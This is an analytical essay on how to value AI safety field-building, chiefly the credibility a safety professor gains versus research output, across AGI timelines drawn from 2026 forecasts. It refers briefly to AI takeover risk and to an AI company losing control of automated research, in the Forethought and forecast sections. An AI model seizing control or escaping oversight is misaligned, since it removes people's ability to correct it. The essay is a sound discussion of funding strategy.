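The most detailed models of field-building, commissioned by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, leave out a large part of the credibility return. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool). A professor counts as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. The models discount research by 20% for each year it is delayed, so one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time. The modellers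 justified that rate mainly by the growth of new research fields, and added that shorter timelines would raise it.

They also acknowledged that their unit gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A professor would therefore get no credit for persuading a senator.

Credibility with other researchers can still affect these models' valuations, because the models count changes in what people choose to study. Although they supposedly count only research, their highest scores go to persuading people to make such changes. The modellers valued a social event at the NeurIPS conference, which cost $5,200, at 150 research years, or 29,000 research years per million dollars. Paying an exceptionally able scientist $500,000 for a year of safety research scored only 170 per million. The event scored higher because it cost only about $15 a guest and the modellers expected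 it to shift its guests' later research very slightly towards safety. One reader who examined the code was surprised that a social event could achieve so much, and the modellers described most of their assumptions as first guesses.

The same method could put a value on a safety professor's influence over colleagues. If a department has 30 other professors, and the newcomer's example moves 2% of their research from irrelevant topics to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, the influence is worth 30 × 10 × 0.02 × 10 = 60 research years for each year the shift lasts. The newcomer's own work on the same topic would count as 100. The 60 is only an illustration, because the 2% is what the models assumed for researchers who entered a prize competition, and nobody has shown that a new hire shifts colleagues' research by that much. For influence over officials, the modellers suggested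 fixing an exchange rate between research years and other goods, but they didn't propose one.

At least one timeline-based valuation does include influence. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a philanthropist whose money builds up two stocks, safety research and influence over AI development. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%. However, this general kind of influence could come from a lobbying office as easily as from a university chair.

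In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors want to spend money only on safety research until AGI arrives. The model lets them set their spending only once a decade, which keeps the calculation manageable. It could therefore hardly capture a three-year lead, even if it counted credibility.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* leaves open what counts as impact. It asks newcomers to write down the probabilities they assign to AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042 alongside their plans, and warns that many of them lack the experience to make much difference if AGI comes soon. Credibility is most useful in governance and outreach, and one reader objected that people who choose research underestimate what they could do through such work on short timelines.

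Credibility appears more readily in funders' published reasons than in the models. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues $2.4 million for safety research. According to its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), programmes like this could "provide leadership for the broader machine learning community". Some of its technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan, but Open Philanthropy expected the grant to be worthwhile even if he followed that plan exactly. Yet the test for renewal was about research, and the funder would probably not renew the grant if half or more of the money went to directions it found unpromising.

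Open Philanthropy paid a publicity firm $17,000 to help promote Stuart Russell's book, which was spending solely on a professor's public reach. Founders Pledge lists "thought leadership" as one of three main ways Russell's centre has an impact, alongside research and field-building. But none of this evidence shows how much credibility results or when, and a timeline-based valuation needs both.

### Adding credibility to the sum

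A valuation that includes both returns looks like this:

value = Σ S(t) × [r(t) + c(t)]

Here S(t) is the chance that AGI has not arrived by year t, r(t) is the research return in that year and c(t) is the credibility return. Σ is the sum over all years. A full valuation would also need a term for the students a post trains.

The doctorate example approximated this sum by using only the chance that AGI would not have arrived by the end of the doctorate. A six-year delay actually removes the first six years from the sum and leaves the rest. The 2023 forecast had a long tail, with an 11% chance of no AGI before 2050. If we draw a curve through its published points and add up the years to 2050, the delay appears to leave roughly 55–60% of the value, rather than 45%.

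To see what credibility adds, suppose that it starts at once and research starts g = 3 years later. Each then returns the same amount every year. Suppose also that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it hasn't arrived already. S(t) then halves every m years, where m is the median number of years to AGI:

S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

The research return is now the same as the credibility return, but three years later. Each year of credibility is worth 2^(g/m) times the matching year of research, so the totals have the same ratio. A value of 2.7 in the table is equivalent to 2.7 years of benefit that AGI could not cut short.

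| Median years to AGI | Value of credibility | Value of research | Credibility ÷ research | Share of both left after a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 4.00 | 1% |
| 6 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 1.41 | 31% |
| 23.5 | 34.4 | 31.5 | 1.09 | 74% |

A valuation that counted only research would miss 80% of the total with a median AGI timeline of 1.5 years, 59% with 6 years and 52% with 23.5 years. It would miss 50% even if the research and credibility returns started on the same day, because the example makes them equally large. Timing accounts for the rest, which is only 2 percentage points with a median of 23.5 years. At that median, the share missed depends mainly on how large the credibility return is in an ordinary year.

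The equal returns are assumed for convenience, and nobody has measured the actual ones. For AI governance, an even split of Dafoe's 80% would imply that credibility returns four-fifths as much as research each year. At that rate, the three ratios would fall to 3.2, 1.13 and 0.87, and research would be worth more than credibility on the longest timeline despite starting later.

The last column of the table shows why the omission matters mainly for people who already hold a post or soon will. Someone who needs ten more years of training loses 99% of both returns if the median is 1.5 years. Adding credibility multiplies that person's value by five, but only from 0.007 to 0.033 of a year's benefit. If the median is 23.5 years, the same person keeps about three-quarters of the value, but credibility's head start is worth only 9%. Early credibility is therefore not a strong reason, on any timeline,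 for a new student to aim for a professorship.

### When research arrives first

A three-year lead for credibility is longer than the rough lags estimated earlier suggest. By those estimates, a newly advertised post brings credibility one to two years before extra research. For a student starting a doctorate, research comes first by about six and a half years. The next table gives the value of credibility divided by the value of research in each case, again assuming equal yearly returns.

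| Which return comes first | Median 1.5 years | Median 6 years | Median 23.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility, by 3 years | 4.00 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Credibility, by 1.5 years (new post) | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| Research, by 3 years | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Research, by 6.5 years (new doctoral student) | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

Short timelines favour whichever return comes first, whether or not that is credibility. If a donor expects AGI within two years, paying for doctorates to create credible professors makes little sense, because nearly all the value of those doctorates would come from the research students do during them. The same donor might do better to give a sitting professor money for computing, since the professor is already credible and the extra research could appear within a year.

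The lags in these examples end at early results, such as a preprint or the first use of the university's name. Measuring to a changed decision or an adopted method instead could lengthen the lead or reverse it.

### Which forecast to use

The three medians roughly cover the range of forecasts that people were publishing in 2026, but the forecasters were predicting different events.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If this continued for another year and a half, AI could complete tasks 16 to 23 times as long. It is understandable, then, that some people take a median of 1.5 years to AGI seriously, although a trend in task length doesn't establish when AGI will arrive.

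Metaculus's list of AGI questions from July 2026 gave median dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. These are just under two years and six years from October 2026. A three-year lead would make credibility worth about three times as much as research under the first median and 1.41 times as much under the second. Forecasts from the same website, presumably made by many of the same people, can therefore support quite different conclusions about credibility.

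The latest median date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave 2047. The institute set a high bar, requiring an AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

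The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40%. If the yearly chance is constant, this implies a median of about 32 years, which cuts the value of credibility's head start from 9% to 7%. But the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for technical safety research, noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, which is closer to the six-year median.

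A valuation should use the date after which papers and persuasion stop helping, and none of these forecasts predicts that date. A weakly general AI could arrive in 2028 while legislatures still pass laws and conferences still review papers. Conversely, an AI company could automate its own research and lose control of the result years before a panel of experts agreed that AGI existed.

A donor who can't decide between the forecasts should average the values in the first table and then take their ratio, rather than average the ratios. Suppose the donor gives equal chances to a median of 1.5 years and a median of 23.5 years. The average values are 18.6 for credibility and 16.1 for research, so credibility is worth only 1.15 times as much. Averaging the two ratios, 4 and 1.09, would overstate this at about 2.5. The correct figure is close to the long-timeline ratio because nearly all the years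 in which a professor could do some good fall in the long timeline. On this calculation, a donor who thinks short timelines are as likely as not should value an early start almost as if timelines were long.

### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

People who focus on short timelines would object that a year of work is worth more if AGI is close. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, examines this view in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Leverage here means how much good someone could do if a particular timeline turns out to be true, regardless of how likely it is. The paper compares three scenarios, in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

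The usual argument for focusing on short timelines is that fewer people will have worked on the problem when AGI arrives and that the risk of AI taking over is higher. Forethought accepts both points but thinks they leave out a lot. Longer timelines allow money, researchers and understanding to accumulate. They also affect how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, and preventing a takeover is worth more if that future would be better.

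Forethought's two estimators thought the future would be worth 29% and 54% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Using the 54% figure, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The 2045 scenario came out worse than the 2035 one, largely because authoritarian governments might have more control by then.

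These numbers are fragile. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and its estimators said they could easily have ranked short timelines highest if they had repeated the exercise on a different day. The reasoning about who should plan for which scenario is more useful. Experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately may well reduce the risk enough on short timelines to make up for the difference. Funders probably can't, because there would be too little time to hire people and build organisations with their money.

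A sitting safety professor has reason to use whatever credibility they have now, in case AGI arrives by 2027. A donor thinking of endowing a chair should think more about AGI arriving in 2035. On that timeline, it matters less that credibility comes sooner than the other returns, and the size of each return matters more.

Forethought's leverage is a total for each scenario, whereas the sum above counts returns by the year. The end of 2027 is about 15 months away and the end of 2035 is more than nine years away, so the later scenario is about seven times as long. To reduce the risk equally in both, a professor would have to achieve about seven times as much per year in the shorter one. Giving short-timeline years seven times the weight would raise the ratio for the undecided donor from 1.15 to about 1.5, which is still far below 4.

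Higher leverage may multiply the value of both credibility and research, so it changes their relative value within a scenario only if it raises one more than the other. Forethought suggests one way this could happen. People in AI safety currently have close ties to the leading AI companies, and their influence over whoever builds the most advanced AI will probably shrink if governments take over or the lead passes to China.

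This seems to favour influence if timelines are short, but mostly the influence of people who work at or with the companies. A professor's standing with officials might become more valuable if a government ran the project. Forethought doubts this, because it expects decision-makers in a government project to be harder to reach than company leaders are today, even after years of building political connections. If the leading project were in China, a chair at an American university would presumably give its holder little influence.

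### Where the worked example could mislead

The example assumes that credibility produces value at a constant rate. In Dafoe's model, an asset has no value until it is used in a decision, and the most important decisions might all come just before AGI. Suppose instead that each return produces all its value at that moment, if it is ready by then. With a single median the ratio is still 2^(g/m), but it changes for the undecided donor. Research that starts three years from now would have a 25% chance of being ready in time on the short timeline and a 92% chance on the long one, or 58% on average. Credibility that exists today is certain to be ready, so it is worth about 1.7 times as much as the research, compared with 1.15 times in the example.

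*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* allows for a "fire alarm", an event shortly before AGI from which the philanthropist learns when AGI will come. The philanthropist then wants to spend all the remaining money. By then it would probably be too late to create a professor, so this is a good argument for having some credible ones in place beforehand. It is a weaker argument for having many, because a frightened government would also listen to company scientists and non-profits, as Britain's Taskforce did in 2023.

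A more damaging problem for the example is that the fourfold advantage depends on leaving out all value after AGI arrives. If each year's return after AGI instead keeps 10% of its value, over a 30-year career and with a median of 1.5 years, credibility is worth 5.4 and research 3.3, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.6. For an event like Metaculus's weakly general AI, which might leave most institutions working as before, 10% could be much too low. Anyone who relies on the largest figure in the table therefore has to believe that AGI will come very soon and that almost nothing a professor does will matter afterwards.

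Double counting would also exaggerate what credibility adds. If a safety method does 10 units of good when an unknown researcher publishes it and 13 when a trusted professor does, the research return is 10 and the credibility return is 3. A valuer who estimates the research return from what professors' papers achieve will get 13, which already includes credibility, so adding another 3 would count it twice. The valuer also has to exclude the person effect, so Russell's reputation can't be counted towards the value of his chair.

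The credibility return could be negative, for instance if the holder of a chair in AI safety told legislators that a real danger was imaginary. An early start increases such harm for the same reason that it increases a benefit. If a professor's credibility takes effect three years before their research and does a quarter as much harm each year as the research does good, the harm would cancel out all of the research's benefit with a median AGI timeline of 1.5 years, but only 27% of it with a median of 23.5 years.
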